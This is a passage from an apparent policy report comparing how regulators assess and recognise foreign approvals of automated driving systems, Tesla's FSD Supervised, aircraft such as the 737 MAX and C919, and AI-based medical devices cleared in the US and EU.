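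The safety case matters more under the UN rules than under the EU regulation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the global text does not prescribe a single performance measure. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that both drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The EU regulation also requires a safety argument, but it sets compulsory tests and some exact thresholds as well. An authority using the UN rules has fewer set tests and thresholds to apply, so more depends on whether its staff can recognise a weak argument.

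The UN rules also require the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, whereas the EU regulation compares it with human-driven vehicles in general. The UN standard is stricter but harder to measure, because accident statistics do not separate careful drivers from careless ones. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the standard, and would not presume any one approach to be better. One company might use crash rates for sober drivers, and another might use a model of how quickly an attentive driver reacts. An assessor would have to decide whether the two targets were equally demanding.

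Regulators could reduce this variation by publishing the methods they will accept. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) calls these "acceptable means of compliance". A manufacturer may use another method if it shows that the method gives an equivalent level of safety, which the authority judges case by case. If the authority agrees, it can add the method to its list. Small authorities would benefit most, since they would have to judge unfamiliar methods less often.

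The two UN instruments and the EU regulation have similar aims for simulation. UN News reported that the UN rules apply credibility criteria to test environments in general, including virtual ones. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) explains how to assess a simulator, structure a safety case and run confirmatory tests, but adds no obligations.

Parts of the assessment procedure are unfinished. In September 2026, Britain pointed out that Regulation No. 185 contains some requirements without a matching instruction for assessors, and some instructions without a matching requirement. An authority might therefore overlook a requirement or check it differently from other authorities. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission proposed in October to harmonise the provisions on auditing safety management systems.

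Britain has also considered whether authorities could approve a driving system separately from the car. A supplier could then sell its system to several carmakers after a single audit. The British paper warned that companies might withhold information and that legal responsibility could be unclear. Separate approval might still be an improvement when the software supplier is foreign, because the authority could question the developer directly instead of relying on a carmaker that may not understand the software either.

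### The United States and China

American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) reports that these standards do not explicitly address fully driverless systems. A car may therefore meet every federal standard for its brakes, lights and seat belts even though no one in the federal government has assessed how its software drives.

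The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces the standards, is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. The proposed chapters cover safety cases, safety management systems and advanced testing methods, which resemble the topics of the UN rules. The agency is accepting comments until 31 July 2027. Companies will be free to ignore the guidance unless the government turns it into binding rules.

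When an American developer brings a safety case to Europe, no US federal assessor will have checked it. But the American system lets companies put cars on the road sooner and collect evidence from real traffic, as Waymo did.

China's approach is closer to Europe's. It published its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. The standard covers systems that need a human to take over on request (Level 3) and those that do not (Level 4). It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. Under China's general vehicle rules, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology must approve a model before its manufacturer can sell it, and designated laboratories carry out the tests. Meeting the standard will therefore become a condition of government approval.

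China helped write the UN rules as vice-chair of the responsible working party, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). China's representative told the working party that the country's national rules were based on the draft Global Technical Regulation but added more detailed provisions. Chinese assessors are therefore likely to examine evidence that includes a safety case, an audit of safety management and test results.

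Some of the detailed provisions specify what a car must do when it can no longer drive safely. A Level 3 car whose driver fails to take over must be able to change lanes, aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic, and switch on its hazard lights. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, it must at least stop in its lane. The driver can't reactivate the system without restarting the vehicle. A foreign authority could repeat tests of these rules on its own track, which would be a better check than reading a Chinese assessor's opinion of a safety case.

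| Rules | Legal force in December 2026 | Who assesses | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | National authority, before sale | Safety concept, audit, authority's tests |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Members can object until the end of January 2027 | National authority, before sale | Safety case, audit, tests |
| Global Technical Regulation | Only through national rules | Each country decides | Safety case, audit, tests |
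| US federal rules | No safety standard for automated driving systems | Manufacturer, before sale | Manufacturer's certification to general vehicle standards |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Published, applies from July 2027 | Government ministry, using designated laboratories | Probably similar to the Global Technical Regulation, with more detailed requirements |

### Whether the audit only checks paperwork

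A common criticism of safety cases is that they test a company's ability to write documents. A British Nimrod, a military patrol plane, had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that its writers had treated the safety case largely as a paperwork exercise because they assumed the aircraft was safe. They had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire.

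A similar failure could happen with a self-driving car. The manufacturer wants approval, so its engineers have a reason to look for evidence that the car is safe and to stop once they have enough. The assessor then reads a persuasive argument and has limited time to find out what is missing. A manufacturer that has already announced a launch date would be under particular pressure.

Defenders of the audits can reply that the authority not only reads the manufacturer's documents but also drives the car, simulates failures and picks test conditions that the manufacturer has not chosen. The documents improve these tests. If an analysis identifies low sun as a danger, assessors know to test the car in low sun, which they might not have thought of with the car alone. The manufacturer must also keep its confidential analysis for years, so investigators can later compare what its engineers knew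 with what the company declared.

Without an audit, a regulator would have to rely on product tests alone, which cannot establish a rate of one death in ten million hours before sale. Zhao and colleagues calculated that good process evidence can greatly reduce the driving required, but a regulator cannot determine from a certificate how much more confident to be in the car. That would require data on how often cars that passed the audit later proved unsafe, and too few driverless vehicles have been approved so far to provide those data.

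Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the EU procedure never resolves the uncertainty about how these vehicles will behave. Authorities limit where the cars may drive, judge their overall behaviour in scenarios and keep testing them after they go on sale, so the public become subjects in a continuing experiment. This is a fair description, although some uncertainty would remain under any procedure that allowed the cars onto the road. The audit can at least reduce the chance that the cars reach the road with a fault the manufacturer's own engineers could have found.

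Newer designs may weaken the audit. A fault tree is easiest to check when separate parts of the software detect a pedestrian, predict where the person will walk and decide whether to brake. In an "end-to-end" system, a single AI model does all of this. At the UN working group's meeting in October 2026, Japan warned that it is hard to see how such systems reach decisions and that investigators may struggle to reproduce a failure or find its cause. It proposed that the group first identify the issues and then consider whether these systems need their own requirements. Until the group settles this, an assessor can ask the manufacturer of an end-to-end system for more tests but has no agreed way to check an analysis of why the model brakes.

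## Accepting another authority's approval of cars and aircraft

A regulator that cannot audit a foreign manufacturer can sometimes use the findings of a regulator that has. Authorities do this routinely for cars and aircraft. They usually have to recognise another country's approval of a car, but for an aircraft they issue their own certificate and decide how much of the original examination to repeat.

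### What a receiving authority can do

The 1958 Agreement, the UN treaty on vehicle approvals, works well for a part such as a headlamp. If the Japanese authority approves a headlamp under a UN regulation, every other member country that applies the regulation must let the manufacturer sell it without requiring more tests or documents. The manufacturer therefore goes through one examination instead of dozens.

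A receiving authority can ask for the information behind an approval, but it can't reject the approval merely because it would have decided differently. The country's main protection is that it can choose whether to apply the regulation. If its officials later find that products on sale breach the regulation, they notify the granting authority, which must get the manufacturer to correct the fault. If the breach is serious, they can ban the products until the fault is corrected.

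The EU has similar rules for ordinary type approvals. An approval from one member state is valid in all 27, but a national authority that finds a serious risk can restrict the vehicle. It must then notify the European Commission, which decides whether the restriction was justified.

Recognition applies more to a vehicle's sale than to its use. In *Mobiliteitsbeleid* (2026), a letter to parliament, the Dutch infrastructure ministry noted that even after driverless vehicles receive European approval, the Netherlands will still have to set the conditions for driving them on its roads.

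Neither system requires a receiving authority to understand what it is accepting. In January 2026 Switzerland asked the UN working party on automated vehicles whether the competence requirements in the draft regulation on self-driving systems would apply to receiving authorities. Britain answered that they would apply only to granting authorities, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. This is sensible for a small country, which would gain little from recognition if it had to employ the same kinds of experts as the granting authority. But without them, it is unlikely to notice a poor approval.

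### What the Dutch authority approved

Tesla's FSD Supervised, which the Dutch authority RDW approved on 10 April 2026, is the best recent test of these arrangements. It is a driver-assistance system, so the rules for self-driving systems do not apply to it.

The Dutch approval of Tesla's FSD Supervised has two legal bases. One is UN Regulation No. 171, which covers this kind of driver assistance and is also applied by other countries. The other is Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation, which allows exemptions for technology that existing rules do not fit. Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026) reported that Tesla's documents covered more than 400 requirements across both.

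RDW did not publish its assessment with the approval. The clearest public accounts of where the system departs from the rules come from the Dutch ministry and from the Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026). Together they suggest this division:

| Feature | Legal basis |
|---|---|
| Assisted steering and speed control with hands on the wheel | Regulation No. 171 |
| Driving with hands off the wheel on motorways | Regulation No. 171 |
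| Manoeuvres that the system starts by itself on motorways | Regulation No. 171, since September 2025 |
| The same manoeuvres on other roads | Exemption, until an amendment to Regulation No. 171 takes effect |
| Driving with hands off the wheel on other roads | Exemption |
| Following the speed of traffic when the detected speed limit is uncertain | Exemption |
| Requirements that do not fit a single AI model | Individual exemptions |

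The ministry expected the amendment to take effect in December 2026 or January 2027, but it would not remove the need for an exemption. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, notes in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* that hands-off driving combined with such manoeuvres in towns and on rural roads goes beyond even the amended rules.

The last row of the table covers a less visible problem. *ADAS L2 developments*, a June 2026 presentation by Gouweleeuw and Mostert of RDW, explains why end-to-end systems, which drive with a single AI model, may not meet all of Regulation No. 171. Engineers cannot always hold such a model to a fixed limit, and testers have trouble repeating a test exactly.

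An applicant for an exemption must explain why the technology is incompatible with the rules, describe the measures that ensure "at least an equivalent level of safety", and present test results that prove it. Another country that accepts the exemption is therefore relying on the first authority's judgment that the technology is safe enough. Two authorities that measure the same headlamp should get the same answer, but they could reasonably disagree about whether a new kind of driving software provides as much safety as the requirements it fails to meet.

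In the EU, an approval under Article 39 is provisional, and other member states may accept it but don't have to. To extend it to the whole EU, the Commission needs the support of the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. This requires votes in favour from at least 55 per cent of member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

The vote also affects other manufacturers. If the Commission authorises the exemption, it must then have the rules adapted to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which any manufacturer could use the new rules. BMW and Ford received exemptions for hands-off motorway driving in 2024, and the rules now cover their systems.

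### How RDW described its evidence

When RDW announced the approval, it said that strict monitoring of the driver made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, issued after a parliamentary debate on 16 June, described the system as "at least as safe as" the others. The later wording is much weaker, and closer to what Article 39 requires.

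According to the same statement, RDW compared European test cars using FSD Supervised with recent Teslas that did not have it. It checked how Tesla had collected its data, and its own experts reviewed the company's statistical analysis. It also carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own, over more than 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads. A comparison between Teslas cannot show that the system is safer than BMW's or Ford's. The June wording is therefore easier to defend on this evidence, though even that wording needs support from the other tests.

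RDW added that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands since the approval without any "relevant incidents", a term the statement does not define. Even if nobody died, the upper bound on the death rate is still about 14 times the estimated rate for EU traffic.

How far RDW relied on Tesla's figures became a political question. Reuters reported on 15 June that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data. The next day the Dutch transport minister, Vincent Karremans, denied that RDW had based its approval on the company's statistics, according to Sterling's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*. Dutch News reported in *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* that Karremans also refused to pause the approval, and said he would consider sharing RDW's research with parliament.

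RDW says that commercial secrecy limits what it can publish. Its general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, had earlier told Reuters, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively." Other approval authorities also handle manufacturers' secrets, so secrecy is not a reason to withhold test results from them, even if it may be a good reason not to publish the results.

### What the other countries checked

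Four days after the Dutch decision, a Tesla policy manager lobbied the Swedish authorities to accept the approval, before regulators had reviewed any documentation, according to emails described in Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026). The company also approached Estonia and Finland. Tesla owners sent regulators so many messages that the company's European policy manager apologised to a Norwegian official for them.

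The emails show that Nordic officials had specific doubts. Hans Nordin of the Swedish Transport Agency was "quite surprised" that the system could exceed speed limits. Jukka Juhola of Traficom asked whether Tesla really meant to allow hands-off driving on icy roads at 80 kilometres per hour. Others asked how the car would handle moose, whether drivers could get round the controls on phone use, and whether the name "Full Self-Driving" would mislead people. But a Danish official wrote that the cars did very well in Copenhagen's rush hour.

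By late November, eleven member states had accepted the Dutch approval: Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium, Slovenia, the Czech Republic, Croatia, Slovakia, Latvia, Finland and Italy (Prior, 2026, *Foreign Policy Journal*). What these states examined varied widely, and so did the approaches of the large countries that waited.

| Country | Position by early December 2026 | Checks or reasons |
|---|---|---|
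| Estonia | Accepted | Had concerns about speeding, but drivers stay responsible |
| Denmark | Accepted | Drivers are fully responsible for keeping to speed limits |
| Slovenia | Accepted | Did not test the system itself |
| Finland | Accepted | Reviewed documents with Tesla and RDW |
| Germany | Has not accepted, but supports EU approval | Discussed technical details and liability with Tesla |
| France | Will vote for EU approval | Tested two cars |

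Vimal (2026), in *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla’s self-driving software*, reports Estonia's and Denmark's reasons. Those reasons establish who is to blame when a car speeds, but not how often it will crash. The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD* says Slovenia recognized another authority's approval without repeating the assessment, which EU law allows.

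Finland's Traficom did more, asking whether a driver could take back control quickly enough when the car made a sudden mistake, since the driver must first reach for a steering wheel that may be turning. It also examined overtaking on winding two-way roads, which, according to the manual, the system does not handle optimally, and the effect of wear on cars that have no regular maintenance inspections. These questions concern Finnish conditions and ordinary drivers, so even a thorough Dutch examination might not have answered them.

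Traficom also looked closely at a setting that let the car exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50 per cent. Tesla argued that without the setting, the car would go too slowly when it misread a sign, or would disrupt traffic that was already speeding. Traficom accepted that drivers needed some flexibility but noted that the setting also allowed deliberate speeding, which is very common in Finland.

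On 30 April the Swedish Transport Administration, which runs the country's roads, recommended a vote against the system unless Tesla removed its ability to break speed limits, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-driving Tech in Europe over Speeding Concerns*. The infrastructure minister, Andreas Carlson, later told parliament that the government's "starting point and ambition" was an EU-wide approval, after an evaluation of the evidence. This position was friendlier, and the trade site EV Wire called it a reversal, but the minister had not promised a vote in favour, and reports in October and November still listed Sweden among the countries with concerns.

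### The vote that did not happen

The committee did not vote on 6 October 2026, although Traficom and others had expected it to decide then. The agenda set aside 25 minutes for further discussion, according to *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026). The Commission then moved the next meeting from 1 December to 15 December, and as of 5 December there had been no vote.

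In the meantime, after pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla cut how far the car may exceed the speed limit from 50 to 10 per cent, tightened its monitoring of drivers and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the speed setting now also returns to zero whenever the car starts, and drivers must hold the wheel above 130 kilometres per hour. The Commission has said that further changes are necessary before it can authorise the system across the EU.

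Germany had already come to support EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software. Its transport minister, Steffen Bilger, said in October that he would push for it to be granted quickly (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). On 4 December his French counterpart, Philippe Tabarot, announced that France would vote in favour (Claims Journal, 2026, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*).

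The Netherlands and the eleven states that accepted its approval have about 29 per cent of the EU's population. Adding France and Germany would bring the total to 14 states and about 62 per cent, which may still not be enough to win an EU vote. Tesla would need at least one more fairly large country, or several small ones. A government that accepts the approval at home is also not committed to voting for it at EU level. In June, Estonia had accepted it but had not decided how to vote.

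Officials have given conflicting accounts of what happens if the vote fails. In November 2025, RDW said that without a majority the exemption would remain valid in the Netherlands and other states could still adopt it. In June 2026, Denmark's road authority said that a rejection would end the Dutch approval, and every national approval that depends on it, after six months. The two agencies may have been describing different outcomes, since a vote without a majority is not yet a formal refusal by the Commission.

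The delay made the product safer in at least one respect. RDW had approved a system that could drive at 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, and the other countries got Tesla to reduce this to 55 km/h. They could do so because Tesla wanted their acceptance and Article 39 let them withhold it. Under ordinary mutual recognition, they would have had to accept the original version.

### How aircraft authorities validate a certificate

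Aircraft authorities decide for themselves whether to approve each new foreign design. The authority in the manufacturer's home country certifies the aircraft first. For Boeing this is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and for Airbus it is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). An authority elsewhere then validates the certificate. It studies the design for novel features and places where its own rules differ, examines those, and normally accepts the first authority's findings on the rest. If it is satisfied, it issues its own certificate, which it can later suspend.

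This form of reliance uses scarce experts efficiently. But the validating authority learns which features deserve attention largely from the manufacturer and the first authority. If they have misjudged a feature, the validating authority may never look at it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

That happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified and EASA validated in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response, until the pilots lost control.

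Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development. The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing gave the FAA listed 0.6 degrees as the most the software could move the horizontal tail. The version in service could move it by 2.5 degrees, and could do so again each time the pilots corrected it. Boeing had not classified MCAS as critical to safety, so another authority had little reason to examine it specifically.

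Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including those of China and the EU, reviewed the MAX's certification. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review of October 2019, found that Boeing's certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. It had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and the reviewers found signs that some of them faced undue pressure. Because the MAX was a new version of an old aircraft, assessors had concentrated on the parts that changed and could miss how a change affected the rest.

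EASA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. It then set its own conditions for letting the aircraft fly again. EASA would approve the design changes itself rather than leave this to the FAA, and it would carry out a broader review of the aircraft. Both accidents also had to be sufficiently understood, and pilots had to be adequately trained.

EASA's review covered MCAS, other flight controls and how pilots would cope with several warnings at once. Its pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. The agency cleared the MAX in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA, and some of its requirements differed. It let pilots silence a distracting stall warning when they knew it was false, and it barred the aircraft from certain high-precision landing approaches. Boeing also agreed to develop another source of data for checking the two sensors.

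EASA could review the MAX itself because it certifies Airbus aircraft and employs the necessary engineers and test pilots. A small country's aviation authority could have kept the MAX on the ground, but it could hardly have repeated that review. Such a country benefits when two strong authorities check each other's work, even if it examines nothing itself.

### China's C919

EASA has been more cautious with the C919, a 737 competitor built by the state-owned Chinese company COMAC. China's aviation authority certified the plane in September 2022, and it has carried passengers in China since May 2023. In April 2025 EASA's executive director, Florian Guillermet, said that European certification would take another three to six years.

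EASA has decades of experience with how the FAA applies its rules but much less with how the Chinese authority applies its own, so it must itself examine more of the C919 before it can judge how far to trust the Chinese findings. The written rules are a smaller obstacle, because China's standards for large aircraft closely follow American ones. The EU and China have also had an aviation safety agreement since 2020, and the C919's engines come from a Franco-American manufacturer that already had European certification for them.

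Commercial rivalry could also slow the examination, since Airbus would lose sales to a certified C919. When an authority takes a long time, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is being cautious or protecting its own industry. EASA could help by publishing the technical questions that remain open, though COMAC might object.

### When acceptance is reasonable

A simple calculation shows what a second examination can add. Suppose that 10 per cent of the products submitted have a serious fault, and that the granting authority misses a fifth of these and approves all the sound ones. The share of approved products with a serious fault is then

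(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2 per cent

If the receiving authority repeats the examination independently and is equally good at it, the share falls to about 0.4 per cent. If it only reads the first authority's file, and half of the missed faults leave no trace there, the share falls only to about 1.3 per cent, even if it catches four-fifths of the others. The file can also mislead, as it did with the MAX, where any authority that relied on the early safety analysis of MCAS would have repeated the FAA's mistake about the system's power.

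A receiving authority should therefore be able to read the file and test the product, though it needn't do both every time. Accepting a headlamp approval without doing either is reasonable, because the standard is exact and any competent laboratory can repeat the measurement. The standard for FSD Supervised is a judgement about equivalence, so countries had good reason to ask for RDW's evidence before accepting its approval. Approvals under the new UN regulation for self-driving systems will be more like the approval of FSD Supervised, since they depend on an assessor's opinion of a safety case. Yet the treaty will require countries that apply the regulation to recognise these approvals.

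Access to evidence must also continue after the first decision. In July 2026 Switzerland asked whether RDW would analyse data from cars in use in the countries that had adopted its approval. According to ETSC (2026), RDW answered that if a situation arose in one of those countries, it would discuss it with the authorities there. This answer leaves unclear who would be responsible for noticing the problem.

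How far other authorities can rely on an approval depends partly on the independence of the authority that granted it. Delegation weakened the FAA's independence from Boeing. COMAC and the authority that certified its aircraft both belong to the Chinese state. In the EU, a manufacturer chooses which national authority to apply to. It must disclose earlier refusals, so it can't quietly try one authority after another, but authorities that earn fees from applicants have a reason to be accommodating. No public evidence shows that this incentive influenced RDW. Other authorities could check by obtaining cars themselves and repeating a sample of RDW's tests, including some that Tesla had done well on, and by running some tests in conditions RDW had not tried.

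## Accepting foreign clearances of medical devices

More than 90 per cent of the medical devices registered in Britain carry the CE mark, which shows approval for the EU market, according to Healthcare Today's *Government confirms indefinite recognition of CE-marked medical devices* (2026). Most devices used in British hospitals therefore arrive without a British examination. The government now plans to recognise the CE mark permanently and to introduce a reliance scheme for devices from Australia, Canada and the United States. Both measures will cover software that uses AI to read scans or suggest diagnoses.

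### What Britain would still check

The UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), named Australia, Canada, the EU and the United States as having comparable regulators in its *Statement of policy intent*, first published in May 2024. The *Government response to the consultation on Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) kept the same four but postponed the decision on CE marks.

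Under the reliance scheme, the foreign approval would replace most of the British assessment. Approved bodies, the organisations that assess devices for the British market, would do most of the remaining checks. How much they check depends on the device's risk class and on how the foreign regulator approved it. Classes run from I, which includes wheelchairs, through IIa and IIb to III, which includes pacemakers. Laboratory tests have their own classes, from A to D. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery (2025) set out the planned checks, of which these are the main ones:

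| Device | British check |
|---|---|
| Class I devices and Class A tests, unless sterile or used for measuring | No outside review. The manufacturer declares that it has a suitable quality management system |
| Most devices in Classes IIa to III, and tests in Classes B and C | An approved body confirms the foreign approval, the British risk class and national requirements such as labelling. It reviews the plan for monitoring the device in use and up to five years of existing data |
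| High-risk implants cleared through the US 510(k) route | The same, plus the claim that the implant is equivalent to another device |
| Software cleared through the 510(k) route | The same as for implants, plus any differences between the two countries that could make the software less safe or effective, and any pre-agreed plan for changing it |

For AI software, the check on differences between countries matters most, because an American program may have been trained on data from patients, scanners and hospital routines unlike those in Britain. But the approved body reviews information that the manufacturer supplies, so the check depends on whether the manufacturer looked for such differences. For AI, the 2024 plan also included a review of the training and test data.

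The 2024 plan also required a full dossier, which nobody would read in full before approval but which reviewers could consult later if something went wrong. The plan excluded custom-made devices and devices that had entered the foreign market through recognition. For example, Britain would not have accepted Australia's approval of a device if Australia had relied on another country's approval. This rule is sensible because otherwise a device could collect several approvals when only one authority had examined it.

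The reliance routes are not yet open. The MHRA said in October 2025 that legislation would come in 2026 and the routes would open from 2027 (*Patients to benefit as UK and US regulators forge new collaboration*). The agency published draft regulations in May 2026, notified them to the World Trade Organization and surveyed affected companies until 19 June (Boyle and Chatzidimitriadou, 2026, *UK Looks To Modernize Medicines And Medical Device Regulation*). Britain and the United States have also agreed to work towards mutual recognition of device approvals. If they achieve it, American devices might skip even the shorter British review.

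### Recognising the CE mark indefinitely

The 2024 plan would have ended recognition of most CE marks and required a British review of those devices. Manufacturers objected to paying for a second assessment, and the government dropped the idea. On 21 October 2026 it announced that it would indefinitely accept devices that meet the EU's current regulations, with no British review before sale.

EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026) reports that 608 of the 1,056 responses to the consultation supported recognition for all the devices in question and 335 opposed it. Another 102 supported it except for devices that Britain puts in a higher risk class than the EU does. Seven of the nine patient groups that responded opposed broad recognition.

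The plan still needs legislation, which the MHRA wants in place before 30 June 2028, when the first of the current time limits expires. Devices certified under the EU's older directives would get only an extension, currently until the end of 2028. Manufacturers would still have to register their devices and monitor them in use, and those based abroad would need a UK representative.

The case for recognition is strong for ordinary devices. A second review of a syringe that European hospitals have used for years would cost money, might interrupt supplies and would find very little. The case is weaker for AI software. In 2024 the MHRA intended to have an AI device's training and test data reviewed even if the device had a CE mark. Under the new plan, nobody in Britain would review that data before the device was sold. A company with both an American clearance and a CE mark could also avoid the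 reliance scheme's checks by using the CE mark. Many companies will want a CE mark anyway, because Northern Ireland requires it.

Recognition also leaves the MHRA responsible for devices whose files are held elsewhere. When the consultation opened, JD Supra's *UK MHRA consults on Indefinite Recognition of CE Marked Medical Devices* reported that the agency would need to consider access to technical files and to the results of regular audits. Providing this access would take manufacturers little effort, since the documents already exist, and would give British officials records to start from when investigating a suspicious incident.

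### What a 510(k) clearance means

Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through a route named after section 510(k) of the country's food and drug law. The manufacturer picks a predicate, which is a device already legally on sale, and must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of three things:

1. The new device has the same intended use as the predicate.
2. It has the same technological characteristics, or its differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness.
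3. It is as safe and effective as the predicate.

A new kind of low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate, so it goes through the De Novo route. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device itself is safe and effective.

The 510(k) route can work well. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that finds diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, through De Novo after a trial with 900 patients. Two years later it cleared a competitor, EyeArt, with IDx-DR as the predicate. EyeArt's maker had run its own trial with more than 900 participants, so the clearance was based on good clinical evidence as well as the comparison.

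But the law does not generally require such a trial, and the predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device. Suppose each new product can be two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate and still count as equivalent. After five generations, sensitivity could fall from 90 to 80 per cent without anyone approving a drop of that size. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) found in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* that more than a third of the AI devices they traced had an immediate predicate that did not use AI. Comparing a trained model with conventional software reveals little about what the model has learned.

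The MHRA excluded 510(k) software in 2024, describing the route as one that "relies on equivalence to a predicate". The exclusion would have kept such software out of the fast route, but its maker could still apply for a full British assessment or a CE mark. It would have affected nearly all American AI devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 such devices and found that about 97 per cent had come through 510(k). Only six had public summaries reporting data from a randomised trial.

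The government reversed the exclusion in July 2025, as the lawyer Trust pointed out in *MHRA confirms international reliance routes, IVD changes, UDI approach*. Of the 287 people and organisations that answered its consultation, 169 supported admitting 510(k) software and high-risk implants, 54 were opposed and 64 had no opinion. Businesses sent 162 responses, while patient groups and the NHS sent two each, so the result mostly reflects what the industry wanted. The MHRA argued that reliance would bring patients new devices sooner and free British assessors to concentrate on products that no other regulator had seen, including new AI.

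The government made acceptance conditional on the manufacturer showing "entire equivalence" on a biological, technical and clinical basis, which is meant to be stricter than the American comparison. Some respondents thought few companies could meet this condition, and others thought it duplicated the FDA's work. Other critics wanted more scrutiny of software that contains AI.

Equivalence to an existing device may be a poor test for AI. The EU's version of the test requires the two devices to have similar software algorithms, but a company rarely has access to a competitor's trained parameters. As with driving software, programs with similar code can behave differently if they were trained differently. An approved body would learn more from a program's results on British patients than from its similarity to another product.

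Recall data give the critics some support. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Patel and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. They found 182 recalls, which affected 60 of the devices (about 6 per cent). The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement error. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled products had no reported clinical validation.

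Too few AI devices have used another route for a fair comparison, so these figures do not show that 510(k) is worse than the alternatives. A recall can also mean that a careful company found and corrected a small fault. The timing of the recalls is still useful to a receiving authority. If Britain waited a year before relying on a new clearance, it would avoid a good share of the devices that later need correction, but it would also delay the sound ones by a year.

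### One audit for several regulators

Device regulators also want evidence about a manufacturer's processes, and the Medical Device Single Audit Program lets several of them share it. The regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States run the programme, and Britain is an observer. A manufacturer hires an auditing organisation that these regulators have assessed and recognised. The auditors check the company against ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in medical devices, and against each country's extra rules. They look at design, purchasing, production, complaints and incident reporting. They return every year and repeat the full audit every third year.

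Auditors grade each failing from 1 to 5. If they find any grade 5 failing, more than two grade 4 failings, a threat to public health or signs of fraud, they must tell the regulators within five working days. Each regulator then decides under its own law how to respond. Canada requires a certificate from the programme for all but the lowest-risk devices. The FDA accepts the audit reports in place of its own routine inspections, but can still inspect a company when it suspects a problem. Britain's 2024 plan would also have used the certificates. Because many American clearances never expire, the British certificate would have lasted only as long as the manufacturer's quality certificate.

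This gives regulators evidence about foreign manufacturers' processes at low cost. It also reduces the problem of regulators' limited legal power abroad, because the manufacturer agrees by contract to let the auditors in. It has the same limits as the audits of carmakers, since the auditors check only a sample of records. The manufacturer also chooses and pays its auditor, so the regulators assess the auditing organisations and watch some of their audits.

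The FDA also sends its own inspectors abroad. In May 2025 it reported doing about 3,000 foreign inspections a year, compared with 12,000 in the United States, across all the products it regulates. Foreign companies often had weeks to prepare, yet inspectors still found serious deficiencies more than twice as often as in the United States. The agency said it would make more foreign visits without warning.

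The FDA cannot force a foreign factory to admit its inspectors, so it uses its control of imports. Under American law, a device counts as adulterated if its factory delays, limits or refuses an inspection. The FDA can then refuse the device entry and put the company on an import alert, which allows officials to detain later shipments without examining them.

This threat works less well for software. A hospital can download a program or send its scans to a server abroad, so no shipment passes through a port. The FDA can still act against the developer's American distributor or warn hospitals to stop using the product, but the agency has to find out who is using it. A factory inspection also shows less about software, because the important work happens during design and training. Inspectors should ask for the records of that work, including results from tests the program failed.

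### PIP breast implants

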